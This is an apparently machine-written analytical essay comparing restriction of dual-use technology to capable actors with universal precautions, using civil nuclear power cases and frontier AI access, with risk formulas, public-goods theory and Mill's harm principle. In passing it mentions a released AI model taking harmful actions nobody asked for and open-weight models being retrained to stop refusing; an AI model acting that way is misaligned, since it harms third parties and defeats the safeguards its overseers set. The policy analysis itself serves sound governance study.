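# Restricting Dual-Use Technology to Capable Actors or Relying on Everyone's Precautions: Nuclear Power and Frontier AI

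## What the choice is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Dual-use technology serves both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, usually civilian and military ones. Nuclear power is the standard example, and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a recent one. Under selective restriction, whoever controls such a technology withholds it from states or organisations that seem unable or unwilling to handle it safely, while others keep it. Under universal precautions, everyone can have the technology, and each user is expected or required to take safety measures. Governments have tried both approaches with civil nuclear power for decades, and governments and AI companies are now trying both with AI.

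A power station in Belarus illustrates the choice. Belarus had never run a nuclear plant when Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, built it two reactors of 1,200 megawatts each at Ostrovets, near the Lithuanian border, with the help of a $10 billion loan from the Russian state. In October 2016 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, reviewed the Belarusian safety regulator. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA makes recommendations to Belarusian regulator* (2016), the team concluded that the regulator still needed government backing and resources to build up its technical capabilities before the first reactor started. The regulator may have improved a good deal in the four years before the first unit joined the grid in November 2020. The second unit followed in 2023, and Belarus now plans a third.

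Lithuania would share the fallout from a bad accident at Belarus's Astravets nuclear plant. In March 2026 its environment minister, Kastytis Žuromskas, told other EU ministers that the plant is only 40 kilometres from the densely populated Vilnius region. He wanted operation and expansion to stop until an independent assessment was done, according to Interfax's *Литва потребовала в Совете ЕС по окружающей среде приостановить работу БелАЭС*. In September the Lithuanian nuclear regulator, VATESI, wrote to Minsk that Belarus had chosen the site without properly assessing how many people live around it. About a third of Lithuanians live in the area the assessment should have covered, according to tv3.lt's *VATESI kreipėsi į Baltarusiją dėl Astravo AE*, and VATESI was still waiting for answers about earthquakes and the crash of a large airliner. Lithuania is an interested party, and its charges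 don't establish that the plant is dangerous. Even if they are wrong, Lithuania bears part of the risk of a plant that it did not license and cannot shut down.

Under selective restriction, somebody would have told Belarus that it could not have nuclear power, or at least not yet. Budnitz, Rogner and Shihab-Eldin come close to this view in *Expansion of Nuclear Power Technology to New Countries*, where they argue that no country should deploy nuclear power without a regulator that has real authority and political independence. In April 2018 they counted four countries building a first plant and 26 more at earlier stages of interest, so a strict reading of the rule could hold back many governments.

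Restricting nuclear power to capable countries is uncomfortable because outsiders would grade a country's institutions and could then deny it a low-carbon source of electricity that they use themselves. They could also make a false exclusion, which shuts out an applicant that would have been safe, or a false admission, which lets in one that is not. Shortly after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Reuters' *Special Report* asked readers to imagine a nuclear plant in a country with rampant corruption and very poor infrastructure. The worry is fair, though Japan, where the accident happened, was rich and had decades of reactor experience.

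Relying on everyone's precautions avoids the insult of judging some actors incapable, and it is roughly what happened at Ostrovets. Belarus got its plant, and its neighbours can do little more than hope that Belarus runs it well. Budnitz and colleagues call the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on nuclear safety, "quasi voluntary" because it provides no sanctions for a state that falls short. The total risk also grows with the number of operators, and the least careful of them can account for most of it.

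One objection to restriction is that it is paternalism, or interfering with someone's choice against their will for their own good. Lithuania's complaint instead concerns an externality, a harm to people other than the one whose choice causes it.

### Accident, misuse and diversion

The term "dual-use" is vague about which harm is meant. The European Commission applies it to items "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", a definition based on the item. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, compares this with definitions from biology that depend on the user and the setting. The US National Academy of Sciences was concerned with legitimate biotechnology that bioterrorists could exploit. A group at the University of Maryland also included harm that well-intentioned research causes inadvertently. Someone who adopts the Maryland definition will want to inspect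 honest laboratories, which a policy against terrorists might not cover.

Harm from dual-use technology can come from accidents, misuse or theft. An accident is harm that a well-meaning user causes unintentionally. Misuse is harm that the holder of the technology intends, as when a government uses its civil programme to make a bomb. Theft occurs when a third party obtains the technology against the holder's will. "Diversion" has two senses. In trade control, it means that goods end up with someone the seller never approved, so it belongs with theft. In nuclear inspection, it usually means that a state moves its own material from peaceful use into weapons, which is misuse.

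Nuclear specialists have a separate word for the work against each danger. Safety is the prevention of accidents and of the radiation releases that follow from them. Security is the prevention of theft and sabotage. Safeguards, in the IAEA's sense, are checks that a state is keeping its promise of peaceful use. (The US nuclear regulator's glossary entry *Safeguards* also gives a domestic sense, which takes in guards and physical protection and so overlaps with security.)

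Competence affects the risk of accidents and theft. It includes whether operators are properly trained, whether the inventory is accurate, and whether guards would notice a missing canister. It reveals little about the risk of misuse, which depends on intent. If anything, a government that wants a bomb is more worrying when its engineers are good. James Acton, who wrote the nuclear chapter in Harris's volume, adds that internal oversight is unlikely to stop a government that has already decided to build weapons. A government with no such ambition can still run a plant carelessly.

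In practice, policy mixes judgements about competence and intent. In October 2026 Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, met the head of the IAEA and questioned the competence behind Rosatom's projects by raising doubts about the safety culture at plants it builds. According to tv3.lt's *Su TATENA vadovu susitikęs Budrys perspėjo*, he also objected to Russia's intent, condemning its manipulation of nuclear safety for military ends in Ukraine. A better-trained regulator in Minsk would address only the doubts about competence.

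### Reactors, fuel and regulators

A power reactor and a bomb rely on the same chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split more nuclei. A reactor holds the reaction at a steady rate, and ordinary power-reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 to explode like a bomb. The main danger is a loss of cooling, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction has stopped. If that heat isn't removed, the core can melt and release radioactive material. For a well-designed and well-run plant, Budnitz and colleagues estimate the chance of core damage at a few in 100,000 per year and the chance of a large release at around one in a million. These estimates are for plants with competent operators, so they aren't evidence that a newcomer would be competent.

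Uranium enrichment is sensitive because the same technology can produce reactor fuel or, if continued, material for a bomb. Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need low-enriched uranium, usually at 3 to 5 percent. Uranium enriched above 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and Acton gives 80 percent as the practical minimum for a warhead.

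Reprocessing is the other sensitive step. Some of the uranium in a reactor turns into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant separates that plutonium from the spent fuel. The plutonium can then be used in new fuel or in a weapon. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that someone might be able to build a bomb once they have about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some experts think a beginner could build one with less.

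A country can run reactors without enriching or reprocessing fuel itself, by buying fuel and storing the spent fuel. Acton, writing in 2016, counted only fifteen states with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, against 71 states and Taiwan with more than a threshold amount of nuclear material. So accidents are the main concern in selling a reactor, while weapons are the main concern in selling an enrichment plant. Reactors still pose some weapons risk, because spent fuel contains plutonium. Russia has agreed to take back the spent fuel from Rooppur, the first nuclear plant in Bangladesh, which would keep that plutonium from both local thieves and future Bangladeshi governments. The two sides have not yet settled the commercial terms, according to Prothom Alo's *Rooppur enters final stage of power generation, when will commercial operation begin*, and the fuel may stay at the plant for up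 to ten years.

Rooppur also shows who does what at a nuclear plant. A Russian company builds the plant. The operator, a Bangladeshi company, runs it and has primary responsibility for its safety. The regulator is the public authority that licenses the plant, inspects it and enforces the rules. It must approve the results of each test before the work moves on, and the first phase alone involved 2,046 tests. The first supply of electricity to the grid was a trial of eight to ten hours. Engineers would then disconnect the plant for checks and reconnect it briefly, and the next phase again needed the regulator's approval, according to Ajker Patrika's *Rooppur plant starts supplying electricity to national grid*.

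Such approvals are only as good as the skill and independence of the people who give them, and a country new to nuclear power has to find those people. Estonia has no nuclear power plant and until now had no nuclear safety authority. It plans to start the authority in 2027 with 13 specialists and grow to around 40 over four years, according to ERR News' *Estonia allocates €2.2M to set up nuclear safety regulator*. Estonia is right to hire its inspectors before anyone has settled on a site.

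### Models, chips and weights

A frontier AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software to run it. To train the model, the developer feeds a neural network enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights step by step until the network does its tasks well. Further training teaches the model, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests. Training takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Using the finished model also takes chips, but far fewer for any one user. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training.

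People can use a model through hosted access or by downloading open weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partner controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can keep records, block some requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them, including by training the model to stop refusing requests. Nobody can recall the copies. Releasing open weights is a bit like giving another country a reactor instead of selling it electricity from a reactor at home, except that a second reactor costs billions while a second copy of the weights costs almost nothing.

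Accident, misuse and theft are risks with frontier AI too. A developer with good intentions may release a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. A customer may use a sound model to break into a computer network, and a thief may copy the model's weights. Reviewing a developer's testing and computer security assesses its competence. Vetting customers mostly assesses their intent, though a careless customer can also cause accidents.

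### What access means, and who can refuse it

"Access" to a technology can mean at least four things.

| Access to | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Enriched fuel, reactor components | Chips, data-centre capacity |
| The finished system | A working reactor | Hosted use of a model, or its weights |
| Knowledge | Reactor and centrifuge designs, engineering skill | Training methods, research skill |
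| Permission to operate | A licence from the regulator | A legal right, or the developer's consent, to run the model |

An actor can have one of these without the others. By 2018 the United Arab Emirates had completed its first reactor at Barakah on budget but did not yet have a licence to run it. Budnitz and colleagues attributed the delay to the time needed to train a staff from more than 20 countries. Bangladesh has a reactor and a supply of fuel but no enrichment plant of its own. Knowledge is much harder to withdraw than permission or fuel deliveries, which can stop later if things go badly.

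It also matters who refuses. A supplier can decline to sell, as Rosatom could have done in Belarus, but the customer can then try another vendor. On the state side, the seller's government can deny an export licence, and the buyer's regulator can deny an operating licence.

A state that can refuse to license a technology won't necessarily consider doing so. In 2009 GE Hitachi applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to enrich uranium with lasers, a method that nobody had yet used commercially. According to Acton, a profitable plant might have encouraged other countries to try the method, and a secret plant of this type might have been harder to detect. But a refusal might have led the Australian firm behind the technology to take it to another country. The commission considered proliferation the executive branch's responsibility, apart from the company's handling of classified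 information, and the executive branch ignored the issue. The commission granted the licence in 2012. The only proliferation assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process was GE Hitachi's own, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

International bodies mostly advise countries on nuclear power. In March 2026 the IAEA reviewed Rwanda's preparations for a first plant, but it describes such reviews as a way to find gaps and doesn't certify a country as ready, according to The New Times' *Rwanda*. International bodies have stronger means of enforcement on weapons. Most states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a breach of its safeguards can be referred to the UN Security Council. Budnitz and colleagues find no equivalent for nuclear safety.

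Neighbouring countries have even less power. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, asked for an agreement on emergency management between Belarus and Lithuania, which would help after an accident but would give Lithuania no veto. Lithuania can at least invoke the Espoo Convention, a European treaty on environmental harm across borders. Cheong and Nivedita S (2022) pointed out in *Enhancing transboundary consultation in the context of nuclear power development* that Southeast Asia had no region-wide framework even for consulting the neighbours of a planned nuclear plant.

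An AI supplier has unusually strong power to refuse customers while its model is available only as a hosted service, because it can cut off their access within minutes. Governments can refuse export licences for chips, but no worldwide body licenses frontier models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer refuse anyone access to that model.

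## How the number and competence of users change the risk

Denying one user a technology protects outsiders only from the accidents that user would have caused. How much that helps depends on how many others have the technology and how careful they are.

Suppose that user i has a chance pᵢ of causing a serious accident in a given year. Suppose also that the users are independent, so that one user's accident makes another's neither more nor less likely. User i then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the chance that nobody has an accident, and the chance of at least one accident is whatever remains:

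1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for short.

A large number of users can make the risk of an accident high even if each user is careful. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of an accident per year, the chance of at least one accident that year is 4.9 percent with fifty users and 39 percent with five hundred.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the formula to an extreme case, in which any one of many people could end civilisation. He found that the median survival time in years is roughly 0.7 divided by the product of the number of such people and each one's yearly chance of doing it. For nuclear weapons he put the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a future biological weapon he counted the roughly 180,000 people who had each published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008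 and 2015. Each of them would need a yearly chance below about 1 in 26 million for civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a century. The count is very rough, because publishing on genetics is a poor proxy for being able to make a pandemic, but no vetting procedure could certify that anyone's yearly chance is that low.

### Excluding weak users or improving them

Most technologies have far fewer users, and those users differ in competence. In an invented example, forty strong users each have a 0.1 percent chance of an accident per year, and ten weak users each have a 2 percent chance.

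| Policy | Users supplied | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone access | 50 | 21.5% |
| Exclude the ten weak users | 40 | 3.9% |
| Bring all ten weak users to 0.2% | 50 | 5.8% |
| Bring only five of them to 0.2% | 50 | 14.0% |
| Exclude users with a screen that makes mistakes | 38 | 7.4% |
| Exclude the ten, but three build their own at 5% | 40 | 17.6% |

The weak users are a fifth of the total but cause five-sixths of the expected accidents. Excluding all forty strong users instead of the weak ones would lower the risk only from 21.5 to 18.3 percent. Sotos points out that if a single user is certain to cause the disaster, it makes no difference how careful everyone else is.

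Training the weak users, if it works, does almost as well as excluding them. The risk is about two percentage points higher, but ten more users have the technology. Training only half of them leaves most of the danger in place, because the five untrained users, at 2 percent each, still add more risk than all the others combined. A programme of universal precautions can therefore fail even if its average record is good.

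Exclusion can also go wrong, both by admitting weak users and by barring strong ones. The screen in the table bars eight of the ten weak users and four of the forty strong ones, so twelve users go without. Most of the harm to safety comes from the two weak users it admits, who add nearly four points to the risk. Barring the four strong users lowers the risk by less than half a point but denies them everything they would have gained. An official whose superiors judge her only by the accident record has little reason to care about that loss.

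In the last row of the table, the screen makes no mistakes. Three of the ten excluded users build their own version without supervision, and each has a 5 percent chance of an accident. That undoes most of the gain from excluding the ten. If a fourth did the same, the risk would be 21.7 percent, slightly higher than if everyone had access from the start.

### A rule for one applicant

The same considerations give a rule for a single applicant. Let b be the technology's annual benefit, H the harm an accident would do to others, and p the applicant's chance of an accident if it gets access. If the supplier refuses, the applicant builds its own version with probability q, and that version has an accident chance of r. Assume for simplicity that the home-built version brings the same benefit and costs nothing extra.

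Admitting the applicant is then worth b − pH. Refusing is worth q(b − rH), because the applicant gets the benefit and poses the danger only if it builds the thing anyway. Refusing is better when

(p − qr)H > (1 − q)b.

The left side is the expected harm that refusal prevents, which is the risk from supplied access minus the risk that home-built versions reintroduce. The right side is the benefit lost through refusal.

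In the example, if refused users cannot build the technology themselves, refusing a weak user makes sense when an accident would do more than 50 times as much harm as a year's access does good. For a strong user, the threshold is 1,000 times. Between those thresholds, a supplier should accept strong users and refuse weak ones. If a refused weak user has a 30 percent chance of building its own version at 5 percent risk, the threshold for refusing it rises from 50 to 140. If that chance is 40 percent, refusal no longer prevents any expected harm, so it isn't justified however harmful an accident would be. States that built their own enrichment plants show that the chance of a refused user building its own version can be well above zero.

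The chance of finding a substitute also grows with time and differs between applicants. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for AI, comparing well-resourced attackers with a scattered population of defenders. In its baseline, attackers need about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders need 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, about 61 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have one. These rates are assumed, but they illustrate how a restriction can delay defenders more than attackers if the attackers have larger budgets. Commey adds that faster substitution by attackers doesn't by itself make release the better policy, because opportunistic misusers, who have few other routes to the technology, gain nearly the full capability from open release.

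### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats accidents as independent, but users who buy the same reactor design or build on the same AI model may fail for the same reason. If the ten weak users always had their accidents together, the yearly chance of at least one accident would fall from 21.5 percent to 5.8 percent, but once in fifty years, on average, all ten would fail at once, perhaps with nobody left to help. Refusing one applicant does little about a flaw that all the others share. Substitution can also have a common cause, since one leak could supply every excluded user on the same day. Commey's model assumes this cannot happen.

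It also treats p as known, but p comes from a safety analysis that may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), written about fears that the Large Hadron Collider might cause a catastrophe, splits the probability of disaster into two parts. The first covers the case where the safety argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. For many arguments, the chance of a serious flaw is above 1 in 1,000. Suppose that an applicant's analysis puts its accident risk at one in a million. If one such analysis in a thousand is badly wrong, and the true risk in those cases is 1 percent, the flawed cases add ten in a million, which makes the total risk about eleven times the applicant's figure.

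H is also hard to estimate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares the losses that nuclear safety models predict with a record of 99 events that each cost more than $50,000. The models significantly underestimated the losses. The recorded losses followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, which means that a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare. The average loss therefore depends mostly on the largest accident physically possible, and a record that doesn't include that accident is a poor guide to the average.

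Refusal also prevents learning. An applicant that never runs the technology doesn't get better at running it, so its p may be just as bad when it applies again in ten years. Other users can't learn from the mistakes it would have made.

Finally, the rule adds b and H as if they fell on the same people. A government that gets a power station's electricity while its neighbours get part of the fallout will count all of b and only some of H. It will then want too much of the technology, or take too little care with it, even if it estimates p perfectly. The inequality doesn't determine whether the neighbours could rightly accept a risk in return for a payment.

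### When the least careful user sets the level

Users also react to one another's care. A public good is available to everybody, and one person can use it without leaving less for others. The usual assumption is that everyone's contributions to it add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described the weakest-link good, for which the smallest contribution sets the amount that everyone gets. A dyke, for example, protects only up to the height of its lowest stretch. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the original article, gives the formula X = min xᵢ, where X is the amount everyone gets and xᵢ is the contribution of person i. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts.

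Security against theft is close to a weakest-link good. If fifty organisations hold the same AI model, a thief needs only one copy and will look for the worst-guarded one. Accident prevention fits this description less well, because even the strong users contribute some of the total risk. Hirshleifer allowed for intermediate cases, in which every contribution counts but the smallest count most.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian worked out how much effort people choose under each arrangement. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful participant, so the others reduce their effort to match. The least careful participant is the one who gains least from reliability relative to the burden of effort. If that burden differs between people, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, because a bigger group is more likely to include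 someone who finds care very burdensome. If everyone is identical, the number of people makes no difference.

Varian finds that strict liability, under which the liable party pays for harm whether or not it was careful, generally fails to prevent carelessness. A user who expects full compensation has no reason to be careful, and in a weakest-link system one user's carelessness reduces everyone's safety. A rule of due care works better because a court or regulator sets a standard and only those who fall below it pay. This is a reason for universal precautions to include a common minimum, provided that every user can afford to meet it.

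Free riding should be least common with weakest-link goods, since anyone who shirks harms himself directly, and most common with best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed both predictions in experiments where the participants moved one after another. This is somewhat reassuring, but a participant who shirks can change his mind, whereas a country that lacks inspectors can't hire them just because it wants to. In slides on global public goods, hosted on the website of the United Nations' economic and social department (UN DESA), the economist Todd Sandler recommends capacity building where countries differ. He also warns that shoring up the weakest links raises a free-riding problem of its own, since each strong user would like somebody else to pay for it.

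Shared responsibility can also become an excuse for the most powerful actors to do less. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) argues that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the leading AI developers and states, which have the most power to make development safe.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

Too many people can go ahead even when none of them is careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a certain step alone, and its value is the same whoever takes it. Each actor estimates that value independently, with random errors equally likely to be too high or too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. The step therefore happens if the most optimistic actor favours it, even if all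 the others think it a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

Their formula has the same form as the one for accidents. Suppose that a step's true value is −1, so it is harmful, and that actors' errors in estimating this value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor will wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about 50 percent with four actors, 58 percent with five and 82 percent with ten, even though no actor has become more reckless. Publishing a powerful AI model's weights is a step of this kind, since one developer that thinks it safe can make the decision for all the others.

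The curse affects restriction too, because several suppliers may each screen the same applicants. Suppose four suppliers independently apply the screen from the example, which wrongly admits two of the ten weak users. If one approval is enough, about six of the ten will find a seller. If all four suppliers must agree, practically every weak user is kept out, but so are about 14 of the 40 strong ones, which Bostrom and colleagues count as the same curse in reverse.

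Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy:

- The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. This is hard when they don't know who the others are, or when sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.
- Each can discount its own enthusiasm. An actor whose decision matters only if everyone else has said no should ask what the others' refusals imply about its own estimate. In a simple version of the model, two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four for one above 1.
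- Each can keep its opinion but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists held off research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the next February could agree on guidelines.

Leaving the decision to national law may only move the problem to states, because the most permissive government then decides. If the decision is put to a vote instead, Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the voters should be those able to take the step or everyone it would affect. Including everyone affected would give Lithuania a say over the plant at Astravets.

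*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that much of what people now count as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and that it isn't clear whether general conformity would have done any good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, cites this concession as a reason to reject the paper's conclusion. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, takes a middle position that seems right. Institutions often catch the mistakes of optimists. A chemist, for example, can propose a doubtful molecule because years of drug trials will follow. The curse matters where no such filter exists, and Armstrong's examples are rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. In the 1920s, there was no effective pollution regulator to stop the makers of leaded petrol.

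### Irreversible harm

Screening out incompetent users after they cause harm is useful only if the harm can be repaired. In that case, letting people try and then correcting them may be the most efficient way to find out who is competent. If the harm is irreparable, competence has to be judged beforehand, even though the judgement will be less accurate.

Giving someone access to a technology can be irreversible. A regulator can withdraw a reactor's licence but can't take back fallout. Nobody can recall published model weights, so Commey counts a one-time loss from open release, separate from ordinary misuse. A refusal is usually easier to reverse. A supplier that refuses an applicant this year can accept it next year. The delay loses a year's benefit, but the supplier may learn something about the applicant. That is a good reason to wait when the harm would be permanent, as long as the applicant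 doesn't spend the year building its own technology.

Admitting users and learning from their accident records is also slow. Suppose an applicant is equally likely to be one of the strong users in the example or one of the weak ones. A strong user has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without an accident, and a weak one has an 82 percent chance. Ten years without an accident therefore raises the probability that the user is strong from 50 percent to only about 55 percent. Regulators learn faster from small failures, such as a skipped test or an alarm that nobody answered, which happen more often and do no lasting damage. Where small failures are visible and people report them, the case for letting users learn is much stronger.

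Some critics will object that this reasoning can justify any restriction. If H is large enough, pH is greater than b even when p is tiny, so the rule would exclude both the most careful user and whoever imposes the restriction.

A reassuring safety argument isn't enough. *Probing the Improbable* points out that the argument itself may be flawed. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* shows that the evidence may rule out only a high probability of disaster. Its example is a dispute over whether a particle collider called RHIC could create strangelets, hypothetical particles that might destroy the planet. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon in similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it, so disaster at the collider can't be highly probable. But on the most conservative figures in the original safety assessment, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent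 chance of surviving if that probability were 1 in 10,000, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

A better answer is that a vast H multiplies both risks in the rule. If refusal leads to an unsupervised version with a high enough accident chance, then p − qr is negative, and a larger H strengthens the case for admission. So anyone who cites a possible catastrophe to justify a restriction has to show that the restriction makes it less likely, after accounting for what the excluded users do next. Some of the doubt about p can also be removed, since *Probing the Improbable* itself acknowledges that independent checks of the models and calculations could make a hidden flaw much less likely, and such checks usually cost less than a ban. The objection still holds where nobody can tell even roughly whether p is larger than qr, because the rule then gives no answer, however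 large H is.

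## When restriction is paternalism, and who is entitled to judge

A refused applicant can dispute the supplier's estimate of its accident risk. It can also argue that the risk is its own to take and that nobody abroad is entitled to judge it. The strength of this second argument depends on whom the refusal protects.

### Whose good the refusal serves

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for paternalism. One party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because it believes the other will be better off. Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to pin down. A single vendor that declines to sell a reactor hardly limits the buyer's liberty, since the buyer had no claim on that vendor and can try another. An embargo that every supplier joins is a much clearer case of interference.

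Suppose that, to protect people in Vilnius, all suppliers had refused Belarus a reactor. The refusal would have interfered with Belarus, but it would not have been paternalism, because Dworkin's third condition requires that the interference be meant to benefit Belarus. Refusing in order to protect Belarusians themselves from an accident would have been paternalism.

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), made this difference decisive. His harm principle lets society use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others, and the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill added that even harm to others doesn't always justify interference. For example, someone who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, but nobody should stop him. So an externality gives Lithuania grounds to object, but doesn't automatically entitle it to a veto.

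In *On Liberty*, Mill discussed the sale of poison, a dual-use good. He accepted compulsory warning labels, because no buyer can wish not to know that the thing is poisonous. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because this would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred that the seller keep a register of who bought how much and for what purpose. This is close to universal precautions, and it suits arsenic because the register helps police catch a murderer afterwards, but it suits a reactor less well because the harm may be too large for catching anyone to matter.

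Most real refusals have mixed motives. Fallout usually reaches a country's own citizens first, so a supplier worried about an accident will worry about them as well as outsiders. Dworkin leaves open how to classify a rule that a legislature passes for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough. A practical way to sort such cases is to ask whether the restriction would still make sense if only outsiders counted. Refusing to supply the plant at Astravets, 40 kilometres from the Vilnius region, might still make sense. The case for refusal would be much weaker for a plant far from any border. The same test works for AI. A developer that stops a customer from breaking into a hospital's network is protecting third parties, whereas one that withholds medical information because the customer might misread it is acting for the customer's own good.

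A state is also made up of many people, who may not all accept the risks their government accepts. A villager near Ostrovets who never agreed to the nuclear plant is more like someone breathing a factory's smoke than someone who chose to smoke. Mill criticised an earlier generation of liberals for believing that a nation needs no protection against its own will once its rulers are accountable to it. If he was right, a government's consent to a risk is not the same as its citizens' consent, especially where they cannot remove the government. This weakens the charge of paternalism, but it gives outsiders little authority, because the villager didn't elect the foreign agency that claims to speak for her either.

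When the harm would stay within the buyer's country, there is a milder option called soft paternalism. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him decide. Suppliers could similarly delay a sale until an independent review has told the buyer's government what its regulator lacks. But that government's informed decision can't settle the matter if the harm would also reach other countries.

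### Mill's exception

Mill limited the harm principle to members of "a civilized community". He excluded children, and also the people of what he called backward states of society, whom he likened to children. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Mill had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India until 1858, so he was hardly a neutral judge of who was backward.

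Competence tests across borders uncomfortably resemble this. Countries that consider themselves mature decide whether others are, and people in some of those other countries remember colonial rule. Mill's criterion for a people's coming of age was the ability to improve through free discussion. He gave no procedure for showing that a people had met it, and the rulers who would have had to recognise the change had reasons not to.

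Mill's ordinary harm principle already allows a restriction that protects outsiders, so the restriction doesn't need his exception. The principle would apply just as readily to a careless Britain. Someone who restricts only poor countries to protect outsiders, without checking whether rich countries pose the same danger, is relying on the exception even if he doesn't realize it.

### Sagan and Waltz on new nuclear states

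The best-known argument about whether outsiders can judge a state's competence concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued that their slow spread might make the world safer. He reasoned that nuclear war is so destructive that even a small chance of retaliation should deter an attack, and that a ruler doesn't need to be very sophisticated to see this.

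Waltz disputed the supposed defects of new nuclear states. Unstable governments seldom start a programme that takes many years to pay off. Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya were the usual examples of rulers nobody could trust with the bomb, but both became cautious when retaliation might have threatened their rule. Civilian control of the army was also doubtful in the Soviet Union and China. Waltz thought many Westerners who feared third-world bombs saw the people there in the old imperial way, as "lesser breeds without the law", and substituted speculation for evidence.

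Scott Sagan answered him in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book that the two men wrote together under the same title. Sagan argues that even if the leaders of new nuclear states are rational, the weapons are handled by military organisations, which follow routines, pursue their own units' interests and hide mistakes. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, according to which serious accidents are bound to happen over time in systems with many hidden interactions and little slack between steps.

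Sagan gives five reasons why new nuclear states should face a greater risk of accidents:

- Poorer states will build cruder weapons. A United Nations inspector said of Iraq's design that he wouldn't want to be around if it fell off a desk.
- A secret programme escapes public scrutiny and often can't test its designs.
- Rivals who share a border have very little time to check a warning.
- A leader who fears a strike on the capital may let lower-level commanders decide when to fire.
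- Political unrest can lead to sabotage or to hasty movements of warheads.

Lithuania now questions its neighbor's safety culture, but Sagan once used a Lithuanian power station as an example of the last danger. In early 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina plant reported a virus in the computer that ran the safety systems, and investigators concluded that he had put it there himself to earn a bonus.

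On accidents, Waltz replied that new nuclear states have "every incentive" to take good care of their weapons, and that there is no reason to expect them to have more trouble than the old ones did. In a later piece, *Waltz Responds*, he also mocked the change in the West's fears: "We used to worry about the strong; now we should worry about the weak."

Sagan answers both the incentive argument and the charge of condescension with the American record. He calls the United States a tough test for his theory because it has a highly professional military under strong civilian control. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a Californian base, then launched the tenth on a scheduled test. Nobody responsible had considered how this might look to Moscow. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles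 so that they could fire them without authorisation, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from superiors. On 28 October the air defence command received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, because an operator had loaded a test tape. The Americans had every incentive to avoid such incidents, but the procedures stayed the same afterwards.

This seriously weakens Waltz's inference from incentives to behaviour, but it doesn't establish that newcomers are worse. Sagan expects the problems to be more pronounced elsewhere, but on his own theory much of the danger comes from large arsenals on high alert. A few unassembled bombs in a locked building are neither complex nor quick to fire. Sagan accepts this, and recommends that the United States and Russia become more like some of the newcomers, with small forces, warheads stored away from missiles, and civilian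 control of the warheads. He is also pessimistic about training less capable states. He thinks efforts to improve civilian control will work best "precisely where they are least needed", and that advice on safety could persuade a new nuclear state that it can safely run a large arsenal on high alert.

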